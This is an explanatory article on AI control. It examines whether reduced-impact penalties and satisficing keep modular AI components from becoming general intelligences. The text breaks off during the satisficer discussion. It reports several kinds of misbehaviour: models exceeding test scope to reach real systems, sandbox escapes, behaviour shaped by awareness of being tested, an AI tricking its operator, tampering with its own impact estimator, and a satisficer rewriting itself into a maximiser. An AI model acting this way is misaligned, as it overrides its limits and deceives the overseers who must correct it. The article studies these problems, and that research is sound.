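# Reduced-impact and satisficing requirements on AI modules, and whether they keep a module from becoming a general intelligence

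## The proposal: an AI made of modules that each do one job

An intelligence module is a part of an AI system with one assigned role, such as understanding language or estimating probabilities. The term comes from *Intelligence modules* (2015), a short post on the forum LessWrong by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong credited the idea to Eric Drexler, an engineer at the same institute. The post is about AI control, the problem of keeping an AI that may be much more capable than its makers from doing harm. Armstrong wanted each module to do only its job. He thought it would help to require that a module have little effect on the world and that it do its task well enough instead of as well as possible. He wrote that both requirements push towards modules that cannot become general intelligences, meaning systems that can learn and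 plan well across most kinds of task, whatever their goal. The opposite is a narrow system, which can do one kind of task and is hard to adapt to others.

The post came out of a two-day solitary retreat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the control of advanced AI, sponsored the retreat, which produced sixteen ideas "of varying usefulness and polish", according to MIRI's *Recent AI control brainstorming by Stuart Armstrong*. In his index to the series, *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), Armstrong put modules among the ideas he felt were most important or most developed. He also gave a principle behind the whole series, "if you want something, you have to define it, then code it". Under this principle, a designer who wants a module to only parse language has to define and code that limit, because calling the module a language parser doesn't impose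 it.

### Why separate the parts

Armstrong imagines an AI with clearly marked pieces, physical or algorithmic. One piece holds the motivation, another estimates probabilities, another models the outside world, and another interprets natural language. To reach its goal, an AI has to make many calculations that would be valuable to people by themselves, and separate modules would give people access to them. People could also reduce each module to a smaller, more understandable version to see what happens inside it.

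Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, made a related argument from ordinary engineering practice. Keeping a system's knowledge separate from its ability to learn helps developers understand both. They can train the learner on known data and compare the results, and use one learning method for many purposes.

Some of Armstrong's other proposals needed the AI to have a part that a designer could access. *Utility vs Probability* (2015), published four days after the post on modules, describes a way to make a maximiser neutral about some event X, so that it tries neither to cause X nor to prevent it. A maximiser has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and it always picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. (In an example from Cold Takes' *The Bayesian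 mindset*, the same arithmetic makes a 1% chance of $500 worth $5.) The designer can add a constant to the AI's utility in the worlds where X happens, chosen so that the AI expects the same utility with X as without it. To find that constant, the designer has to read the AI's own probability estimates, which a separate estimator would make possible.

The same post contains an awkward result for anyone who wants to cut motivation and estimation apart. Take an AI that must choose between two actions, α and ω, and an event X that it cannot affect. The expected advantage of α over ω is

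P(X) × (advantage if X happens) + P(not X) × (advantage if X does not happen).

Suppose X has probability 1/3, and α does better than ω by 5 if X happens and worse by 4 if it does not. α's expected advantage is 5/3 − 8/3 = −1, so the AI picks ω. If the odds of X double, from 1:2 to 1:1, the advantage becomes 5/2 − 4/2 = +1/2, and the AI picks α. If the probability stays at 1/3 but all the utilities in the worlds where X happens double, the advantage becomes 10/3 − 8/3 = +2/3, and the AI also picks α. Armstrong shows that the two changes always agree, up to a constant that does not affect the choice, so an AI with altered beliefs behaves the same way as one with suitably altered utilities.

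One commenter recalled a textbook, Bernardo and Smith's *Bayesian Theory*, as treating the two functions as one whole that can only be divided arbitrarily. That seems a little too pessimistic here, since a designer can still insist on a separate estimator and score its predictions against what happens. But you can't tell which piece is the motivation and which is the estimator by watching the choices of the whole AI, so someone has to impose the division and then check each piece separately.

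### An opaque AI designs its successor

The checking matters because the designer, in the scenario that Armstrong mentions, is an opaque AI, one whose workings people cannot read. It designs its successor and has to deliver it as a series of modules.

Drexler explains how people might end up in such a position. In his scenario, AI has reached rapid, open-ended self-improvement, and nobody understands the contents of the resulting systems. People use them anyway because of commercial and other pressures, and no full solution to the dangers is ready. His plan is to have the opaque AI write the most compact general learner it can, and then to train specialists from copies of that learner. Armstrong's scenario likewise uses a system nobody can read to build one that people can read.

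A reader of the post asked for a citation to Drexler's contribution, and Armstrong answered "Not yet published, alas"; the report is dated the following month. The reader also pointed out that OpenCog, a general AI project, already had a modular structure. That is a fair point, but in an ordinary modular project people draw the boundaries between the parts and write or train each part themselves. In this proposal, a system that its users have reason to distrust sets the boundaries, and the users must judge from outside whether each module matches its label.

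A capable designer may also meet the letter of a requirement but miss its point. *Restrictions that are hard to hack* (2015), another post in Armstrong's series, gives the example of a parent who wants a child to play quietly and will check at midnight. A child who knows this can play quietly all evening, or can make as much noise as it likes until 23:59, fall silent for two minutes and start again. Armstrong hoped to tell the two apart because the second pattern reveals what the rule was. In the post on modules, he treated this method as an obvious way to help separate them. He later added a note that it does not seem to work as stated, so the modules proposal cannot rely on it.

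### The parser that is really something else

Armstrong mainly worries that a module would have properties that people didn't ask for. His example is a natural language parser that is a general intelligence motivated to understand language.

Such a parser might even beat every genuine parser on a parsing test, because working out what a sentence means often takes some knowledge of the world, which a general intelligence could acquire. Its output need not look suspicious. But anyone who replaced its motivation would have a general intelligence with a new goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong had defended a version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent, arguing that superintelligent agents could have essentially arbitrary goals. If he is right, the disguised parser's intelligence would not restrict it to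 goals about language.

He also has the opposite worry, that the modules might fit the problem, or each other, too closely. The parser might work perfectly, but only inside this one AI. People could not then test it elsewhere or reuse it, which would remove much of the reason for having modules. So the designer has to avoid making modules too general or too specialized, and fixing one fault can easily make the other worse.

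### Armstrong's remedies

The post offers about a dozen remedies, most of them a sentence or two long. Several concern size and simplicity. The oldest is Drexler's idea that a module must be as short a program as its purpose allows, since a general intelligence would supposedly be surplus code. Shortness alone can hardly be enough, though, because Drexler's compact learners are general. Another remedy is to begin with an AI that already has modules and track how they change as its intelligence grows. A third, which conflicts with the first, is to have the AI make the module longer, and so more transparent, without making it more capable. Armstrong also suggests checking that the mapping from inputs to outputs is about as complex as the task. The AI might have to present that mapping as a primitive recursive function, which is roughly a program where the number of repetitions of each loop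 is fixed before the loop starts. Such a program always finishes, and people can follow it more easily than one that may loop indefinitely.

Adding noise addresses the opposite fault, which is that the shortest possible program for a task may depend on every detail of its surroundings. Armstrong would give the new AI slightly different data from the old one's, alter the modules a little, allow bugs, and require the modules to keep working. Standard methods against overfitting could also help, but he warns that they would need to be calibrated to avoid pushing the modules towards general abilities. This is a real danger, because the surest way to cope with any disturbance is to be able to work out what has gone wrong and adapt.

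He would also ask for statistical accuracy instead of perfect performance, which is the remedy closest to the everyday meaning of "good enough". A parser that has to get every sentence right must resolve rare cases that depend on obscure facts or a speaker's hidden purpose. A parser that only has to be 95% accurate can get those cases wrong. The lower standard removes one reason to put a general intelligence in the parser, but it doesn't prevent the parser from containing one.

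Armstrong's requirement of distance from other abilities concerns what the module could become rather than what it does. The module's program should be far, by some measure of modification, from any program with other capabilities. The disguised parser fails this requirement because changing only its motivation would make it a builder of world models. Two narrow modules are probably further apart. Under a companion test, the module's performance should fall if the world were substantially different but hold up if the same information arrived in a very different form. A general intelligence would presumably adapt to the different world and so fail the test.

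The last group depends on what Armstrong calls false counterfactuals, where an AI plans as though some extremely unlikely event had happened. The designing AI could imagine that its modules will be connected to modules from other AIs with other motivations. Or it could be required to make a module that is of little use as a starting point for an AI with the opposite goal, even if that AI can flip a certain number of the module's bits. In another variant, the AI dictates the design to a smart programmer while imagining that the programmer will neither survive nor get to program the modules outside. Presumably this leaves the AI with nothing to gain from slipping something extra into the instructions.

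Armstrong's *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015) addresses a further problem with imagined worlds of this kind. Suppose the unlikely event is that the signal to switch on an AI fails to arrive, with a tiny probability ε. People in that world might conclude that all their models are wrong and behave wildly, or they might just press the switch again, and then the AI would be planning around a world of no use to anyone. Armstrong proposes adding an ordinary obstacle that blocks the signal 1% of the time, and making the two failures look the same to people. Anyone who sees the signal fail will then believe, with probability about 1 − 100ε, that the ordinary obstacle blocked it, and will stay calm.

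### The claim about general intelligence

Armstrong writes that, in general, "all the reduced impact/satisficing requirements" push towards "modules that cannot become general intelligences". This claim, which comes right after the demand about an AI with the opposite goal, gives the proposal its wider interest.

Reduced impact means that a system must leave the world much as it would have been without that system. Arbital's *Low impact* illustrates this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose self-replicating broomsticks keep overfilling a cauldron; a low-impact agent would have an incentive to fill the cauldron with as little effect on everything else as possible. A satisficer usually means an agent that accepts any option meeting a set threshold. Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), from twelve days earlier, uses the word more loosely, for an agent that tries to achieve a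 goal "without making huge changes on the universe". A satisficer in that sense is already a low-impact system, which may be why he joins the two terms with a slash.

Armstrong asserts the claim without deriving it. He does not say which of his remedies count as reduced-impact or satisficing requirements, and he calls the post the beginning of the process of defining them and asks for suggestions. He also combines a weak claim with a strong one. The weak claim is that the requirements "push towards" something, which describes only a tendency. It is plausible that a designer who must deliver a modest, merely adequate parser that uses few resources will more often deliver a narrow one. The strong claim is that a module "cannot become" a general intelligence, which covers every change somebody might later make to it. A tendency in the design process does not establish the strong claim, so it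 needs a separate argument.

### Where the limit sits

Whether a limit survives such changes depends a good deal on where it sits, and there are two places for it. The first is the module's own goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the goal of a low-impact AI as

U = u − μR,

where u is the utility function for the task, R is a penalty that grows with the AI's impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The baseline for measuring impact is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. An AI with this goal prefers plans that change little. It may still be extremely intelligent, and the paper in fact aims at low impact from an AI that is already very powerful. In Armstrong's parser, a penalty like this would belong to the motivation, and whoever took the motivation out would take the penalty with it.

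The second place to put a limit is in conditions that the module's design must pass before anyone uses it. *Defining a limited satisficer* sets several such conditions. Armstrong writes S(u) for a satisficer with utility function u, and M(v) for a maximiser of some other function v. One of his conditions is that changing S(u) into S(v) should have little value for M(v). This condition concerns what an outsider could make of the satisficer, so a design might pass because its machinery is of no use for v, even if the satisficer doesn't care about being hard to convert. A limit of this sort could survive a change of goal, but it is much harder to check because the checker has to consider changes that nobody has made yet.

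### Ways to repurpose a module

Repurposing a module means getting it to serve a different goal or task. There are at least five ways to repurpose the parser.

- Someone gives it a new goal and leaves the rest alone. This is the case Armstrong worries about most, and for a general intelligence with a separate motivation it might be a very small edit.
- Someone leaves the module as it is and feeds it new inputs. A parser with enough general ability might produce a plan if the text it receives calls for one.
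- Someone retrains it, so that new data change what it has learned. Drexler would have specialists begin every task from the same saved state, which stops them accumulating knowledge from one task to the next, but only for as long as their operators keep to the rule.
- Someone combines it with other modules. Drexler warns that safe components might make up a risky system, and says outright that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves for this reason.
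- Another AI uses it as a starting point, copying or altering whatever saves it work.

A penalty in the module's goal helps most with new inputs, where the goal at least stays in place. It does little about the first and last items on the list, since whoever repurposes the module can discard its goal. Design conditions can cover more of the changes, but each covers only those it describes. Distance from other abilities is relevant to small edits and perhaps to retraining, and the demand about an AI with the opposite goal is relevant to use as a starting point. Of the five changes, combination is the least protected against. Only one remedy involves other modules, and in it the designer imagines the parser connected to parts from other AIs. If this means that the parser must still work when connected, a parser that passes will be easier to combine with other modules.

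## How a reduced-impact requirement works and what it limits

Armstrong and Levinstein use the formula U = u − μR for a low-impact AI. The task utility u has an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to, while the penalty R has no limit. Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example of an AI that gets utility for each paperclip up to a thousand and nothing for any after that. Once it has made a thousand, a bigger factory would add nothing to u and could add a lot to R. If u had no limit, a large enough gain in paperclips could always outweigh the penalty for a large impact.

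Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the attempt to switch the AI on failed. To make that physically possible, they propose sending the signal that starts the AI along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI estimates how the world will probably go in each case, and R grows with the difference. They would also put the AI in a sealed box, to hide whether it is on rather than to contain it, so that any visible difference has to come from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence.

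Designers could choose other baselines, but Naiff and Goel's review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), finds a fault in each. If the AI compares the world with its state on the first day, it has a reason to stop people from changing things. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose, it has a reason to undo its own past effects, even where people have since made plans around them. If it compares each action with doing nothing from now on, it avoids both problems, but doing nothing can itself be harmful, as when a self-driving car stops steering in a bend and crashes.

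### Three measures of impact

Every action changes something, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small changes grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many other small things could have swung the same election. Their measures therefore count only differences that somebody could predict beforehand.

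The first measure uses a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on all of these variables. If V stands for one complete set of values, then

R = the largest value, over every V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|.

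Armstrong and Levinstein think the measure would need millions or even billions of variables, in the hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to any value, so the measure has to prevent it from gaining that control.

The formula can greatly understate an AI's impact when there are many variables. With twenty independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low, any exact combination has a probability of about one in a million. An AI that forced one variable high every time would raise the probability of some combinations to about two in a million, so R would be only about one in a million, even though the AI controlled that variable completely. Armstrong's earlier post added up the differences over all combinations, which gives 1 here and seems a much better choice. Armstrong and Levinstein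 do allow for "softer" versions of their formula.

A second way to measure impact is to ask how much it matters to know that the AI is on. The designer takes a large collection of utility functions, ideally broad enough to include something close to whatever people care about, and a large stock of other facts. R is the largest difference that knowing X makes to the expected value of any of these functions, given any of those facts. Learning that an AI has been switched on changes expectations about almost everything if the AI is about to take over the world, but hardly matters if it will only filter some spam.

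The third measure treats an effect that nobody can detect as a small one. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at the world perhaps fifty years later and receives the evidence a little at a time, in random order. They measure the share of the evidence the reasoner needs before the evidence seen so far is ten times as likely under X as under ¬X, or the reverse. An AI that has remade the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample would be enough. They define the penalty R as this share, which can't be right, because a larger share means a smaller impact and the penalty would have to rise as the share falls.

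Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought that penalties like these would make an AI more dangerous. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its accidental effects. In his example, a boxed AI answers "yes" to a question, and the person who reads the answer sneezes. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

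Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had two replies. The first was that the AI can always do nothing, so if u lies between 0 and 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1. The designer then needs a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and still leaves some useful plan with a positive score. The second was that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. An AI that can't tell which sneeze will stop which hurricane won't change its forecast for Florida because of a sneeze. These replies answer the Florida example fairly well, unless the AI is extraordinarily good at predicting weather. But the first reply assumes that doing nothing has no penalty and that some useful plan has a small one. Christiano himself doubted that a generally useful version of the idea was possible.

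### Charging an agent for changes in its own power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, charge an agent for changing its own ability to reach goals. The designer picks a number of auxiliary goals, which the agent is not supposed to pursue. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(a), the most it could expect to achieve on that goal if it took action a now and afterwards pursued only that goal, as well as possible. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing, written ∅. In one common version the penalty is

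sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| over all the goals ÷ sum of Qᵢ(∅) over all the goals.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing the agent could score 2, 3 and 5 on them. If it took over a factory, it could score 6, 7 and 9. The penalty for the takeover is (4 + 4 + 4) / 10 = 1.2. If it picked up a box, the scores might become 2.1, 2.9 and 5, and the penalty would be 0.02.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so the agent has a reason not to amass power or, as Naiff and Goel point out, improve itself. This brings the penalty closer than the others to a limit on power, although it has a gap for subagents. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that randomly generated goals still produced cautious and effective behaviour. The experiments used gridworlds, which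 are small worlds made of squares, so they are weak evidence about an AI with many more ways to gain power.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

All of these designs need a value for μ, the weight of the penalty. Suppose an AI can do nothing, carry out a modest plan or carry out a drastic one.

| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 0.01 | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
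| Modest plan | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8999 | 0.89 | −0.1 |
| Drastic plan | 1 | 5 | 0.95 | −4 | −499 |

The modest plan beats the drastic one if 0.9 − 0.01μ > 1 − 5μ, so μ must be above about 0.02. It beats doing nothing if 0.9 − 0.01μ > 0, so μ must be below 90. The AI chooses the modest plan for any μ between these two values. A designer could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful.

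This comfortable range depends on the modest plan having almost no impact. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that such plans exist in many cases. If people can tell that the AI has done something, they may report and discuss it, and the news alone might affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole later development of AI. Suppose the modest plan's impact is r instead of 0.01. It then beats the drastic plan only if μ is above 0.1 / (5 − r), and it beats doing nothing only if μ is below 0.9 / r. Both can hold only if r is less than 4.5. If r is 4.5 or more, no μ makes the AI choose the modest plan. It chooses the drastic plan when μ is small and does nothing when μ is large.

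A designer can miss the usable values of μ even when r is below 4.5. At r = 4.4, they run only from about 0.167 to 0.205. A designer who starts at μ = 1 and keeps halving it will go from 0.25, where the AI does nothing, to 0.125, where it picks the drastic plan. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might spend a million steps in the range where nothing happens and then pass over the safe range in one step. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice the jump, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

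Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the system is running, and they do this for agents built on language models. Their method adapts the attainable utility penalty. A main agent proposes several actions, and the list always includes a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring. A group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, scores every action on the list. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's. After each step, the system observes whether any harm occurred and updates the weight, which they call λ:

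new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here α is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a harmful step and 0 for a harmless one. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless steps cancel out one harmful step. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below α, even if an adversary picks the situations, as long as a large enough λ eliminates harmful actions.

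The method let weak overseers constrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. It also substantially reduced ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games, and in both tests the rate of violations was close to the target. This is progress on the problem of choosing μ. But a λ that is too low can be detected only when something harmful happens, so the method suits agents that make many small, visible mistakes. It offers little protection against an AI whose first mistake could be irreversible. The agent in the SWE-bench test also remained as capable and hostile as before, since the overseers only chose among its proposals.

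### Exempting the output

If useful work always has some impact, a designer can exempt the part that people want. Armstrong and Levinstein let the AI send a message, O, and leave its contents out of the penalty. They add a device that sends a random message if the AI is off, so that any message has at least some chance of appearing without the AI. The first measure of impact then becomes

R = the largest value, over every V, of |P(V given X and O) − P(V given ¬X and O)|.

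The AI now compares a world in which it sent O with a world in which the random device happened to send the same words. The message has the same effects in both worlds, so they add nothing to the AI's penalty. If the AI also copied itself onto other computers, that would happen only in the world where it sent O, and it would be penalized. But if the message persuades a reader to build a weapon, the weapon exists in both worlds and the AI isn't penalized. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this and call the method an unsafe output channel. It confines the risk to the message, which people have to deal with some other way.

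This exemption is large for a module. A language parser's whole job is to pass its output to other parts of the AI. A penalty that ignores that output guards against a parser that secretly does something besides parsing, but not against one that puts something harmful in its parses.

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a narrower exemption, which depends on the result. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. Later, people announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The AI must have low impact given a successful announcement, which would have had a one in a thousand chance without it. The AI can therefore make success likely, but it has to keep the rest of the world close to how it would have looked if the random device had happened to pick the best stock. This seems safer than exempting any message the AI sends,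 but it only works for tasks that could plausibly have succeeded by chance. They also suggest splitting a task, such as aiming a laser, between two low-impact AIs.

### The abilities that a penalty needs

The penalty is part of the AI's goal, so it doesn't change the AI's abilities. Some versions even require abilities that a narrow module wouldn't otherwise have.

The first measure shows this most clearly, because to calculate R, an AI has to forecast what will happen in Dhaka and Shanghai with and without its own activity. A simple parser couldn't tell the two cases apart, so R would be close to zero for everything it did. Armstrong and Levinstein consider limited foresight helpful because it makes accidental effects easier to tell from deliberate ones, but too little foresight makes the penalty useless. The penalty can restrain a module only if the module has a good model of the world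 and of its own place in it, which is a large part of what a general intelligence needs. So at least in this form, a reduced-impact requirement may work against the narrowness that Armstrong hoped it would encourage.

The attainable utility penalty has a similar effect. An agent that can compute Qᵢ for every action can also pursue goal i, by choosing the action with the highest Qᵢ at each step. An agent with a hundred auxiliary goals can therefore pursue a hundred goals that its designers never wanted it to pursue. Someone could repurpose it by deleting the penalty and having it pursue one of them. The penalty also applies when the agent loses abilities, so an agent that starts out generally capable has a reason to stay that way.

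A designer could try to avoid this by keeping the world model in a separate module, which calculates R and vetoes the parser's plans. The parser could then stay simple, but the limit would depend on both modules, so anyone who used the parser elsewhere would be using it without the limit.

The arrangement would also depend on the honesty and accuracy of the module that estimates probabilities, which Armstrong and Levinstein raise as an unsolved issue. The AI calculates R with its own estimates, so an AI that alters its estimator may also alter its penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in its future versions, but admit that this isn't fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to tamper is especially strong here, because an AI that comes to believe its impact is low can pursue its real goals more freely.

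An AI can also have wrong beliefs without any tampering. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. If those models had calculated an impact penalty from what the testers told them, they would have estimated almost no effect on the real world.

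### A general intelligence without ambition

An AI with small goals can still have large abilities. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an example called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. Its goals are limited by a short time horizon and a sealed room rather than by an impact penalty.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes and chooses its actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then the episode is over, so power outside the room can't increase the reward it was trying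 to maximize.

None of this makes BoMAI less intelligent. It starts with a vast collection of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as it learns, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, and BoMAI learns from the results. The chance of such an episode falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run BoMAI's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, whatever tasks the operator rewards. They expect it to do far better than people, because people probably learn only a small part of what they could from their observations.

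The proof that BoMAI lacks ambition is harder. BoMAI might learn a world model in which its reward is a number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the episode. It would then have an incentive to trick the operator into arranging the change. Cohen and colleagues address this by favouring world models that need little memory to predict an episode. They assume that a model needs extra memory to track outside events during the episode and link them to the reward. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the preference for small memory gets stronger.

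These conditions require the true world to be among BoMAI's models, which makes BoMAI far too computationally demanding for any real computer. The theorems describe only eventual behaviour, so they allow bad behaviour early on. BoMAI's answers also have the same weakness as an exempted output channel, because BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and correctness helps it only as far as the operator can recognise it.

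Still, the design shows that limited goals and general ability are compatible, even if it isn't practical. Someone could easily repurpose BoMAI by making it count the rewards from all future episodes and connecting it to the outside world. The same learner and planner would then have a reason to seek power. Cohen and colleagues regard power-seeking as the normal result of maximising reward.

### Conduct and ability in current models

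Language models now provide some practical evidence that conduct and ability can change separately. Giving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a limited task didn't keep its side effects small. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

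A later version, Mythos 5.2, seems to behave better. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests it was less likely to escape from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. It didn't become worse at finding the kind of flaws attackers use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying that it roughly doubled the discovery results of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1.

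In a test with 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off. If Mythos 5.2 stayed in its sandbox more often only because it had become less able to get out, we would expect weaker results.

The sandbox results may overstate how much the model's conduct has improved. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic hasn't shown how much the belief that it is being tested changes the model's behaviour, so nobody can say how much of the restraint would remain in ordinary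 use.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters block high-risk security work and most biology research, and an Opus model answers those requests instead. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters. A customer who moves from Fable to Mythos gets help with tasks that Fable's filters blocked, and Anthropic doesn't have to train the model further.

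## How satisficing works and why a plain satisficer is not limited

The other half of Armstrong's claim concerns satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s for the way people choose when they can't find or work out the best option. Someone selling a house can't compare every offer that might arrive, so they settle on an acceptable price and take an offer that meets it. Simon called such a standard an aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that behaviour changes once the chooser reaches this level, which makes satisficing more than a low-effort approximation to the best choice. The seller stops looking for buyers but is no worse at finding them than before.

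### Three kinds of satisficer

People who write about AI use the word for at least three different agents. Suppose that each of them wants nine paperclips.

- **A threshold on expected utility.** The agent accepts any plan that it expects to produce at least nine paperclips on average. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) uses this definition.
- **A capped utility function.** The agent counts paperclips up to nine and gives no value to any more. It then maximises the expected value of this capped count.
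- **A search that stops.** The agent considers plans one at a time and carries out the first one that passes some test.

A commenter on Armstrong's post distinguished the threshold agent from the capped agent with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none. The expected number is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰¹ = 10, so the threshold agent accepts the gamble as readily as a plan that is certain to make nine, although the gamble would almost surely produce nothing. The capped agent values the gamble at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it makes the nine paperclips. The stopping search takes the first acceptable plan it finds, which could be either one if it tests plans by their expected number of paperclips.

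The capped agent is still a maximiser and has a maximiser's faults, although it looks the most sensible of the three here. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, and otherwise it has made none. The threshold agent's expected count is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets its threshold. The capped agent gets no credit beyond nine paperclips, so its expected score is only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and it gains by checking its work repeatedly. Armstrong warned that such an agent might count its paperclips obsessively. The task utility u in the low-impact formula U = u − μR has a cap of this kind, so the penalty has to stop the agent from going to extremes for a little more certainty.

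*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents Simon's aspiration level as a utility function that assigns 1 to any outcome above the level and 0 to the rest. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function maximises its chance of passing the level. It too would put great effort into raising that chance from 99.9% to 99.99%.

The stopping search is closest to Simon's house seller. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes an algorithm that explores until it finds an action whose average reward is above the aspiration level and then keeps using it. To score an action, the basic form of the algorithm subtracts the aspiration level from the action's average reward and multiplies the difference by the share of past trials in which it chose that action.

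Suppose two actions both give an average reward of 0.6, and the algorithm has chosen one of them 80% of the time. If the level is 0.5, the scores are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so it sticks with the familiar action. If the level is 0.7, the scores become −0.08 and −0.02, so it switches to the less familiar one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows that when no action can reach the level, the algorithm never stops exploring. A stopping rule therefore restrains an agent only if the agent can reach the level.

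### How a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong's 2011 argument is about a threshold agent that can rewrite its own program. It starts from an inequality:

E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U).

A maximiser of U always makes the decision with the highest expected U. A satisficer with the same abilities sometimes makes a worse one, so replacing it with a maximiser can't lower the expected U unless other agents punish maximisers. Suppose the satisficer has a complicated strategy that would meet its threshold. It could also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to the maximiser, which is easier if the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless very well-made rules prevent them from turning themselves into maximisers.

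The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, which is a weaker claim than the post's title. If the satisficer already expects to meet its threshold, it has no reason to prefer the change. When a commenter raised this, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the requirement by itself, while staying a satisficer might not. He had also tried to define an agent that must keep meeting its threshold, but couldn't get the definition to work. Once such an agent reached the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information could lower its estimate.

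Another commenter, BruceyB, found a case where the satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally the Satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and goes on a game show, which begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected total is therefore

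½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below the target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and take the ten, so it would expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

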